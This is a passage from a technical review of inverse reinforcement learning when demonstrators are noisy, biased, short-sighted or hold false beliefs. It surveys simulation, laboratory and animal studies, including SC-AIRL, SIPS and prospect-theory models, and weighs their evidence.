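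This is consistent with Skalse's result that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward in maximum-entropy IRL, because that result assumes the analyst knows the demonstrator's exact policy. With five demonstrations, random errors do not average out, and the less noise the analyst assumes, the more each error counts as evidence about the reward.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme mismatch. Its method infers a distribution over rewards from up to four kinds of simulated feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, ratings, and signals to stop. The analyst assumed σ = 0.1 for the demonstrations, but the true value was 10. If two actions differ in value by 1, such a demonstrator picks the better one 52% of the time, while the analyst expects it to do so almost always.

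The table shows the true reward that policies earned after being trained on the inferred rewards, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and approximately optimal behaviour scores 100. The three grids contain a cliff, a sparse reward and a trap. The analyst had one demonstration on each grid.

| Grid | Demonstration only, noise as assumed | Demonstration only, far noisier | All four kinds, noise as assumed | All four kinds, demonstration far noisier |
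|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 80.4 | 15.0 | 100.0 | 38.1 |
| Sparse | 95.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Trap | 46.5 | 43.0 | 95.3 | 73.0 |

The scores for demonstrations alone reflect two effects: a demonstrator this noisy reveals little, and the analyst misreads what it does reveal. Baur and colleagues did not repeat the test with the correct noise level, which would have separated the two. However, the score was at least 70 on the cliff and sparse grids with any two of the other kinds of feedback and no demonstration. A misread demonstration therefore seems to have been worse than none. The difference is clear on the cliff grid but less certain on the sparse one, because the averages come from ten runs and have standard errors of 13 to 17 points.

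When the analyst had all four kinds of feedback, the score stayed at 90 or above on every grid even if the comparisons, ratings or stop signals did not fit the assumed model. A similar misfit in the demonstrations did more damage, and demonstrations are the only kind of feedback that ordinary IRL uses.

### Treating a bias as noise

If a demonstrator's mistakes are systematic, an analyst can still fit a noise level and hope that it accounts for them. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with three biases. Myopic demonstrators had a low discount factor, "extremal" demonstrators cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and optimistic demonstrators overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting the noise level instead of using the default reduced regret for the myopic and extremal demonstrators but not for the optimistic ones. Even where fitting helped, regret was often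 much higher than with a correct model of the bias.

The most extreme myopic demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.1. The Boltzmann model fitted its behaviour almost perfectly, with nearly the same noise level whatever the true reward was, so it passed the usual checks. But most of the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so the analyst using it could not tell which was right. An analyst with the correct model of the bias achieved lower regret.

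*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied a wider range of biases, producing each by changing one part of the equation for Q. Changes to the transition probabilities represented optimism or an illusion of control, changes to the rewards represented loss aversion, and changes to the discounting represented three forms of short-sightedness. The simulations used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and the analyst had to choose among 64 possible rewards. That was few enough to calculate the exact posterior, so errors could not come from an imperfect algorithm.

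When the analyst treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise, inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The analyst's choice of model also mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had. In one small grid, a demonstrator who could see only four steps ahead went to the nearer of two rewards, and the analyst concluded that the nearer reward could not be worth much less than the distant one.

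These losses look much larger than those of Shah and colleagues, partly because the measures differ. Chan and colleagues used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the analyst gives to the true reward. An analyst who keeps the prior gives each of the 64 rewards a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.2. An analyst who becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true reward a probability of 1/1,000 has a log loss of 6.9. The wrong reward may still recommend the right destination, in which case the loss would be zero by Shah and colleagues' measure.

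A roughly correct model of the demonstrator's bias was often good enough. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Inference was also better than under the Boltzmann assumption when the analyst confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor when the demonstrator had a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

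### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues also compared biased demonstrators with rational ones when the analyst had the correct model of each. Every type of irrationality except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour, which they had expected to be the most informative. With trajectories of 30 steps, a moderately optimistic demonstrator led to the best inference, followed by one who thought all possible outcomes of an action were almost equally likely, and then by one with a little Boltzmann noise.

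This is possible because a rational demonstrator may behave the same way under many different rewards. In one of their grids, the rational demonstrator always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one is worth. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it has any value, so their choice shows whether it does.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation. A car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the analyst had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between the two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight. The analyst knew each driver's planning horizon, and typically gave the true weight a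 probability of about 50% with a horizon of three, 44% with a horizon of five, and 25%, no better than guessing, with a horizon of seven.

A second inference method recovered the relative weights almost exactly with a horizon of three but got them badly wrong with a horizon of seven. Optimising the reward inferred with the horizon of seven still scored 86%, on a scale where 0% was driving straight on at constant speed and 100% was the best possible score. The test was small, with only one true reward, and the search for the weights started from the correct answer.

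These results show that limited foresight doesn't always hide preferences, but not that it usually reveals them. Many of the settings that Chan and colleagues tried, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse, and their main comparison uses the best setting for each bias. Inferring preferences more accurately than from a rational demonstrator also requires a precise model of the bias, and an analyst watching real drivers would have to infer their planning horizons as well as their preferences.

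### Limited attention

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that drivers choose a set C of objects to attend to, then plan as if nothing else existed. The probability of each set is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C))

Here V(C) is the true value of the plan that results from attending only to C, and |C| is the number of objects in C. Attending to an object therefore carries a penalty of 1, and the driver tends to do it when it improves the plan by more than 1. The bias term adds a weight for each object of a certain type. Attention-aware inverse planning infers these weights from behaviour.

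Banerjee and colleagues tested the idea on small grids where the reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice makes the car slip to one side 40% of the time. One simulated driver had a weight of −10 for ice, so attending to a patch was worthwhile only if it raised the expected reward by more than about 11. Crossing a patch between two cones lowers the reward by 4 on average, so this driver usually ignored such patches and drove across them.

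They then tested whether standard IRL could explain 100 of this driver's trips as the result of a preference. The analyst knew the true reward but could add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones, and could adjust the noise and the discount factor. No combination reproduced the behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the best-fitting IRL driver crossed one and largely avoided the other. The IRL driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

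This supports the prediction reading, but only for an analyst limited to those two bonuses. A separate reward for each action on each square could match how often the driver takes that action there, as the log-policy reward does. It still wouldn't capture how choices on the same trip are related, because the simulated driver decides what to attend to at the start and sticks with it.

Banerjee and colleagues used the attention model to estimate three bias weights for each of 1,000 simulated drivers, from 125 trips each. The estimates were accurate for cones and ice but much less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour.

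Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method in ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the 215 drivers under study were simulated, and each attended to only one other vehicle at a time. The method recovered their biases reliably from about 12 minutes of driving each. In these tests the analyst knew the reward and had to find the bias, which is the reverse of the usual IRL problem. They leave inferring the reward and the bias together, and testing on human drivers, to future work.

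## Laboratory tests with people whose payoff is known

An experimenter can invent a game with fixed scoring rules, pay people for points, and compare the inferred reward with the rules. This test is less conclusive than one with a simulated demonstrator, whose reward is programmed, because people may also get bored or dislike crashing for its own sake. A mismatch could therefore come from an error in the algorithm or from a participant's real preference.

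Few studies make this comparison, and most measure prediction or task performance instead. One exception is Hong and colleagues' test with ten Lunar Lander players, in which the analyst had to infer where the landing pad was.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It uses data from two games.

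In the first test, 52 people played a game in which they had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads, seen from above on a screen. Each unit of forward movement earned 5 points, and reaching the top earned another 50 for every second left. Hitting a car ended the round and deducted 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the car's colour. Participants played 5,803 rounds in total and could each earn a bonus of up to about $3.60, depending on their score.

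In the second game, 47 people drove along a three-lane road with 35 other cars. Points per second grew with the square of speed, up to 144. Drivers lost 200 points if they crashed. A round ended when the driver crashed, ran out of fuel after 60 seconds, or overtook every other car. Crashes ended 72% of the rounds.

Kim and colleagues assume that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Their method, SC-AIRL (state-conditional AIRL), adds this assumption to the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. For each participant, it trains four policies with different planning depths: 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. To evaluate an action under a policy of depth h, the algorithm counts the rewards of the next h steps explicitly, and a separate network, called a critic, estimates the value of everything after that.

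All four policies share one reward. A discriminator learns it by telling the participant's actions from those of the policies. The algorithm then freezes the reward and the policies and fits a router, a small network that gives each depth a probability p(h | s) in each state. The predicted behaviour is a weighted average of the four policies:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

The sum is over the four depths. If the router puts most of the weight on the two-step policy whenever a car is near, the model describes a pedestrian who plans less far ahead when in danger.

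Depth restricts the policy less here than in the café example. The two-step planner never counted the meal at the restaurant, but a policy of depth 2 could learn from its critic that the meal is there. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfectly accurate critic, every depth would lead to the same judgement of each action. In practice, different depths produce different behaviour because each critic learns from limited experience. On the highway, deeper policies braked more and crashed less, and in one training run the crash rate fell from 87% at 12 steps to 78% at 24.

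### Predictions in new rounds

The researchers held back 8 of the 40 maps that all pedestrians had played and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios. They compared SC-AIRL with standard AIRL, which plans over the whole future, and with two reduced versions of SC-AIRL, one that uses a single depth and one that keeps the mix of depths fixed within each round.

The first two columns of figures show how often the person took the model's most probable action. For the other columns, each model played whole rounds itself.

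| Method | Pedestrian actions predicted (%) | Highway actions predicted (%) | Pedestrian success rate minus participants' (points) | Average gap from each driver's crash rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 | −13.6 | 25.7 |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9 | 62.9 | +27.0 | 16.3 |
| SC-AIRL, one depth | 61.0 | 65.4 | +10.2 | 19.4 |
| SC-AIRL, fixed mix in each round | 61.7 | 67.5 | +12.3 | 18.1 |
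| SC-AIRL | 64.7 | 71.8 | +7.8 | 17.0 |

SC-AIRL predicted about 10 percentage points more of the pedestrians' actions than standard AIRL, and 9 points more of the drivers'. Only part of this gain came from letting depth vary with the situation. On the pedestrian task, a single policy with a depth of five steps predicted 6 points more than standard AIRL. On the highway, in one training run, standard AIRL predicted 62.4% of actions, an equal mixture of the four policies 68.8%, and the full method 72.0%.

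Some of the gain may come from averaging several policies, whatever their depth. The comparison did not include a mixture of four policies with the same depth, which would have measured this effect separately. The algorithm also fits the router directly to the participant's actions, an advantage that standard AIRL lacks.

Behaviour cloning predicted best on both tasks. On the highway task, however, drivers pressed nothing at 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a program that always predicted "no action" would have matched behaviour cloning and beaten every reward-learning method.

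A more demanding test is how much probability a model gave to the actions people took. Kim and colleagues report the average negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better. Behaviour cloning scored 0.95 on the pedestrian task and 0.62 on the highway task, SC-AIRL scored 1.58 and 1.51, and standard AIRL scored 15.67 and 4.42. Giving each of the five actions a probability of 20% would score 1.61, so SC-AIRL was barely better than guessing. Standard AIRL was far worse because it often gave almost all the probability to an action that the person did not take.

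Reward-learning methods did better than cloning when the models played whole highway rounds. The cloned policies' crash rates differed from the drivers' by 25.7 points on average, almost as much as those of a program that always crashes (27.1 points). Small mistakes had probably led the cloned policies into traffic that their training data didn't cover. Standard AIRL came closest to the drivers' crash rates, so modelling depth did not help on this measure. Each driver had only eight held-out rounds, so part of every crash-rate gap is due to chance.

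On the pedestrian task, participants reached the top in 52% of the held-out rounds. Standard AIRL's success rate was 27 percentage points higher than theirs, and SC-AIRL's was 8 points higher. Standard AIRL would therefore rank above SC-AIRL on task performance but below it on predicting the participants' behavior.

These results support the prediction reading for AIRL on these two tasks. They do not establish that limited foresight caused AIRL's poor performance, since AIRL also did badly with nearly optimal demonstrators in the running and hopping benchmarks. Kim and colleagues tested the router on simulated behaviour with the four policies fixed, but they have not yet tested the whole method on artificial players whose foresight they set themselves.

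### Little change in the inferred reward

If the assumption of full planning were badly wrong, correcting it should change the inferred reward. To measure the change, Kim and colleagues correlated the two methods' rewards for each participant, over all five actions in states the participant had encountered. They also compared repeated training runs of the same method.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrian | Highway |
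|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and standard AIRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Repeated runs of standard AIRL | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On the highway, switching methods changed the inferred reward about as much as rerunning the same method. On the pedestrian task, switching made a small additional difference, which was consistent across people. For 46 of the 52 participants, the two methods agreed less with each other than SC-AIRL's runs did among themselves.

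Modelling planning depth therefore changed the predicted behaviour much more than the inferred reward. It removed about 70% of standard AIRL's excess success at crossing roads, but changed the reward only slightly more than a repeat run would have. One explanation is that assuming full planning had distorted the reward very little. That would count against the wrong-reward reading, at least for these games.

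However, this agreement doesn't show that either method is accurate, because both learned from the same people with similar networks and could make the same mistakes. The critics also weaken the planning limit, so SC-AIRL may correct too little to change the reward much.

Comparing the inferred rewards with the scoring rules would help decide between these explanations. The study's appendices give the rules of both games in detail but do not make the comparison. Kim and colleagues use the inferred reward to describe what a participant values within one game. They say they do not treat it as the true reward or transfer it to other environments. They judge success by prediction and by how closely the models' play resembled the participants'.

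The policies' training would also complicate a check against the score. Besides the inferred reward, every version of AIRL received part of the real payoff at the end of each round. In the pedestrian game, this was a bonus for finishing early and a penalty for a collision or for running out of time. In the highway game, it was a penalty for crashing. The policies could therefore learn to avoid cars even if the inferred reward did not penalize hitting them.

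SC-AIRL also drops AIRL's value term h. The discriminator gives the probability that an action came from the person as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

When the policies imitate the person perfectly, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so f equals log π(a | s). Without the shaping term h, f is the inferred reward, so perfect training would produce the log-policy reward, which does not transfer. Standard AIRL keeps h, but its reward here depends on actions, so the theorem that guarantees recovery does not cover it either.

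Neither reward simply copied the participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian states into ten groups by the person's position and the distance to the nearest car. Both rewards favoured moving up over waiting in all ten groups, although participants waited more often than they moved up in six of them. Favouring moving up at least agrees with the scoring rules, since moving up earns points and waiting earns none.

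The highway rewards look less like the score. Both gave a lower reward for accelerating than for keeping the same speed, although points grow with the square of speed. Potential shaping could account for this difference, so the EPIC distance, which ignores such shaping, would be a fairer test. The analyst would also have to decide which score to use, because the bonus for overtaking every car was 36 points per remaining second on the players' screens but 144 in the published code.

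### Inferred depth and personality

The highway data come from Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*. Their 47 participants also filled in a questionnaire on impulsivity and did two standard laboratory tasks, one about choosing between smaller immediate and larger delayed rewards and one about holding back a response. Performance in the driving game correlated more strongly with self-reported impulsivity than performance on those tasks did. Lee and colleagues also analysed the driving with AIRL, but their main finding is about how well behaviour in the game reflects a personality trait, not whether AIRL recovered the drivers' rewards.

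Kim and colleagues looked for similar correlations with the depth that their router infers. Among pedestrians, the inferred depth varied less in people who reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.03). The correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.11) after they controlled for participants' game scores. It almost disappeared (−0.08) when they stopped training the router early, which gave the best predictions of held-out actions.

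The result for impulsivity was stronger on the highway. The router inferred deeper planning when another car was close ahead, and this shift was larger in drivers who rated themselves as more impulsive. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for score. For pedestrians, the router inferred shallower planning in danger, and the correlation between this shift and self-rated impulsivity was not statistically significant.

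For highway drivers, rankings of who shifted most had correlations of only about 0.2 between separate training runs, so it is uncertain whether the router measures foresight in individual people. If people's choices become more or less noisy near a car, that could also look like a change in depth. The researchers suggest checking the measure by manipulating foresight directly, for instance through time pressure.

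### False beliefs about a game's physics

A player who misunderstands the controls can plan carefully and still crash. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with 12 people who played Lunar Lander. They gave their algorithm the reward and used it to estimate the physics that the players seemed to believe in.

The method assumes that players are Boltzmann-rational given what they expect each action to do. In the equation for Q, it replaces the real transition probabilities with believed ones, then searches for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely. One task is not enough to identify those beliefs, because the actions of a player who always tries to reach the same spot could be explained by a belief that every button leads there. Each player therefore made five attempts at each of nine landing sites.

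The players tended to crash as though they underestimated gravity. Their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, in which forces are weaker and the craft moves less at each step. Reddy and colleagues used this version to build an assistant. For every button press, the assistant works out where the player expects the craft to go, then chooses the action that comes closest to taking it there in the actual game.

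Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, and the order varied between participants. With the assistant, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the experiment measured task performance and compared it only with unassisted play. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even if the inferred beliefs were wrong. Slow reactions are another possible explanation, since someone who reacts late may play as though the game ran more slowly. Reddy and colleagues note that people might understand the real physics but plan with a simpler model because they lack the mental resources to use the real one, in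 which case the apparent false belief would be a planning limit.

They tested reward learning only on simulated players, on a 7 × 7 grid. The players had mixed up the direction buttons, so pressing "left" might move them down. Maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn useful rewards when it assumed that the players knew what the buttons did. It succeeded when the algorithm first learned the players' beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known goals. Learning the beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Even here, they measured success by how much true reward a policy collected when it optimised the inferred reward.

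In simulation, then, inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong reward when the demonstrator has false beliefs, and a better model of the demonstrator corrects the error. Like Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, the correction relies on tasks with known goals, and the analyst has to assume that the person has the same beliefs when pursuing a goal the analyst doesn't know.

### Attitudes to risk

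Knowing the payoff does not reveal how a person weighs uncertain outcomes. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people recruited online what they would do at a yellow traffic light while returning a rental car. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and stopping meant a late-return charge. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated this chance, some let participants estimate it from earlier cars, and others left it vague. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

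In every condition, most people chose to stop. At a 5% risk, stopping was the wrong choice by the study's payoffs, because the expected cost of a ticket was only $25. A Boltzmann model cannot predict a majority for the worse option, because adding noise moves its prediction no further than an even split.

Kwon and colleagues compared this model with one based on cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. The theory changes both the payoffs and the probabilities before the Boltzmann formula applies. A gain R becomes R^α, and a loss of size L becomes −λL^β. If λ is greater than 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Each probability p becomes

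w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with separate values of the exponent for gains and losses. If γ is 0.6, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 13%. The risk of a $500 ticket then weighs about as much as a certain loss of $67, before the other adjustments.

The risk-aware model predicted the participants' choices better than the Boltzmann model did, especially when they chose the worse option. It also has five more parameters, so some improvement in fit is unsurprising. In a second experiment, a robot arm used the risk-aware model to predict which cup a person would reach for, and kept out of the way. People preferred this robot to one that used the Boltzmann model, and they stacked cups more efficiently with it.

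In the traffic-light question, the answers at one light also do not show why people choose as they do, even though the experimenters set every dollar amount. An IRL algorithm with a Boltzmann model would have to infer that people mind a ticket far more than its price suggests. According to prospect theory, they instead overestimate a small risk. But some participants may disapprove of running red lights, in which case the algorithm's inference would be closer to the truth.

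### Mistakes that people repeat

The usual Boltzmann model treats each choice as a separate draw, so it predicts that a driver who takes a wrong exit today is no more likely to take it tomorrow. People's mistakes are often more consistent than that. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) replaces the probabilities of single actions with a distribution over whole policies, so that a person's habits link their choices over time. After observing a few actions, the model updates the distribution and predicts that the person will repeat the same kinds of mistakes.

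Laidlaw and Dragan compared this model with others trained to imitate people. They report that it predicted human behaviour and supported human-AI collaboration as well as those models did, with far less data. These results again measure prediction and task performance. The model predicts behaviour from a reward, which is the reverse of IRL.

The idea still matters for reward inference. If a driver misses the same turn ten times, the usual model treats this as ten pieces of evidence that the driver prefers the other road. A model in which people tend to repeat their mistakes would treat it as little more than one. The probability it assigns to a wrong reward would therefore rise more slowly, but researchers would still need some other way to tell a habit from a preference.

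### Thirsty mice

Researchers can control motives more directly in animals. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) used recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth to develop a form of IRL in which the animal's goals can change over time. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) reports that ten mice with restricted access to water explored 127 locations for seven hours, and could drink at one of them at most once every 90 seconds. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that Ashwood and colleagues' processed data contain 200 trajectories from these mice and 207 from mice with free access to water. The inferred reward at the water should therefore be high for the water-restricted mice and much lower for the others. This checks only one feature of the reward, and later studies have mainly compared methods by how well they predict behaviour.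 The 2026 method reached an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out behaviour, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method, and inferred three goals: seeking water, returning home and exploring. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a rarer kind of check, comparing the rewards inferred for mice exploring an arena without any set reward with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals about reward. The correlation was about 0.3, which is independent evidence that the inferred rewards reflect something in the animal but accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

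## Tests of models that infer planning limits

Some algorithms use the same behaviour to infer what a person wants and how their planning falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the two cannot be separated using behaviour alone, so each algorithm assumes a short list of possible goals and a particular kind of planning limit. Researchers have mostly judged these algorithms by whether their inferences match those of human observers, whether they predict moves in recorded games, or whether their estimates rise with skill.

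### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person by five unknowns: the value of each outcome, the person's beliefs, how steeply they discount delayed outcomes, whether they foresee their own discounting, and the amount of Boltzmann noise in their choices. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the steepness. The algorithm tries many combinations of the five unknowns and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the observed actions.

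In their examples, people walk through a small town to find lunch. The town has two identical doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the first shop, which was closer. The algorithm infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is a naive hyperbolic discounter, who set out for the café without expecting to be tempted.

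If Alice is naive, her path also shows roughly how much she values the café. Suppose, for simplicity, that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, the shop is three steps from the start and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5. Alice sets out for the café, so its value divided by 6 must be more than 1.5. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for its full 6. She goes in, so the café's value divided by 3 must be less than 6. The café is therefore worth between 9 and 18.

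Beth has similar preferences but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations, and gives the second more weight if Beth probably believed the noodle shop was open.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the café, then rated four explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the routes with no background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a simple preference. The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three leading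 explanations for each route.

The third experiment came closest to testing preference inference. Fifty people saw the same walker choose a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café. This range includes 50%, so the participants may have been undecided. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

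### Searching, acting and searching again

The simplest model of short foresight is an agent that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, like the two-step planner outside the café. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute this model to Evans and Goodman's 2015 workshop paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, among others. The model suits tasks with rewards along the way. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent has no reward to plan for until the end is within that number of steps.

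Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume instead that people know their goal but search for only part of the route, follow that part, and then search again. The search examines possible future states one at a time. It picks state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−(c(s) + h(s))/σ)

where c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, and σ is the amount of noise in the search. The guess, called a heuristic, can be wrong in systematic ways. In a maze, for example, it may ignore locked doors, so the agent heads straight for a door without collecting the keys it needs.

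Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), runs this model forwards for many hypotheses at once:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal and an empty plan.
2. For each hypothesis, it draws a random search budget, 38 states on average, and searches towards the goal until the budget runs out. The route found so far becomes the hypothesis's partial plan.
3. It observes the agent's next step and gives more weight to hypotheses whose plans predicted it.
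4. When a plan runs out, or no longer fits where the agent is, it draws a new budget and searches again from there.
5. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the likely ones and drops the unlikely ones. It may also give some a new goal, or a new plan from the point where their predictions went wrong.

A goal's probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain it. SIPS searches only when a plan needs extending, whereas Bayesian IRL must calculate the value of every state for every possible goal before it can interpret a single step.

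The tests used four tasks: driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL. The ordinary version sampled states at random to calculate their values. The other sampled only states on the test routes, which would be unknown in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the route, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

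| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block words | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

SIPS and Bayesian IRL ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so their running times are only roughly comparable. The number of states examined is a fairer comparison. In the gem task, SIPS examined about 2,100 states, while ordinary Bayesian IRL examined 250,000.

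Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks, largely because its value calculations had not converged. In the small taxi task, where they did converge, it beat SIPS late in the route. The version of Bayesian IRL given the routes beat SIPS late in the route on all four tasks, although SIPS did better on three of them after a quarter of the route. The advantage of SIPS in this table is therefore mainly speed and early recognition of the goal. The ordinary version's failures are not evidence that assuming full planning leads to the wrong goal.

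Some test routes were optimal and others were flawed, and the flawed ones came from the same model of limited search that SIPS assumes. Even on the flawed routes alone, the version of Bayesian IRL that was given the routes ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on three of the four tasks, again after three-quarters of the route. An agent that takes a detour usually still approaches its goal eventually, so a model that assumes full planning can identify the goal late in the route.

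Full planning is a much worse assumption when a mistake is irreversible. In one maze, the agent picked up a key, walked past the door to the red gem, and used the key on the first of two doors guarding the blue gem. It could no longer reach the blue gem because it had not collected the other keys. SIPS rated blue the most likely goal, while Bayesian IRL rated red most likely throughout and stopped updating its probabilities once every gem was out of reach. This supports the view that assuming full planning can lead to inferring the wrong reward, but only four of the illustrated routes were analysed in this detail, and two of those ended in failure.

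### People's own plans and judgements

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to judge the agent's goal on ten gem-maze routes, six of them flawed or failed. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL given the routes. The pilot had only eight participants according to the main text, or five according to the supplement.

A second pilot provides rarer evidence, because the researchers assigned people's goals and so knew what they were trying to do. Five people each completed 30 problems in the gem and block tasks. After three-quarters of the route, SIPS ranked the assigned goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words, where guessing would give 33% and 20%. The researchers did not run Bayesian IRL on the same routes, so the result does not show whether modelling limited search helped.

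Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended SIPS to cover two more kinds of mistake. An agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the intended word, and it can carry out an action it did not plan, such as dropping a block. They showed people 16 routes in each of two tasks and paid them according to the probability they gave the true goal.

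In one maze, the agent used a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and got stuck at the second. Participants and the full model both identified red as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A Boltzmann model shifted towards yellow, the only gem still within reach. In the block task, an agent that wanted to spell "pear" first built "paer". People and the full model inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it was fewer moves away from "paer".

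Across all the routes, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze task (18 people) and 0.86 in the block task (27 people). It fitted better overall than the Boltzmann model or versions that left out one kind of mistake. But the Boltzmann model did well on planning mistakes in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes resembled random errors because they took only one or two moves to undo. In the maze task, when the only mistakes were random actions, models that allowed only for random actions fitted slightly better than the full model. Modelling planning limits separately therefore seems to help mainly when their effects last.

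The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same human judgements. This favours a flexible model, although the full model did better than the Boltzmann model under most settings they tried.

### Inferring how long people search

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate how much computation people do before they act. They give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one becomes hard to find without becoming longer. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch because it depends only on the true values of the routes, which have not changed.

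Their model assumes that a person runs a search algorithm for a limited number of steps, the budget, and then acts on the best answer so far. The budget can vary, so the model averages its predictions over budgets, as SC-AIRL does over planning depths, with weights that depend on the group a person belongs to, such as beginners at chess. The search algorithm must be able to stop at any point and give an answer. A single run up to the largest budget then produces the answers for all the smaller ones, so considering every budget takes no longer than considering the largest.

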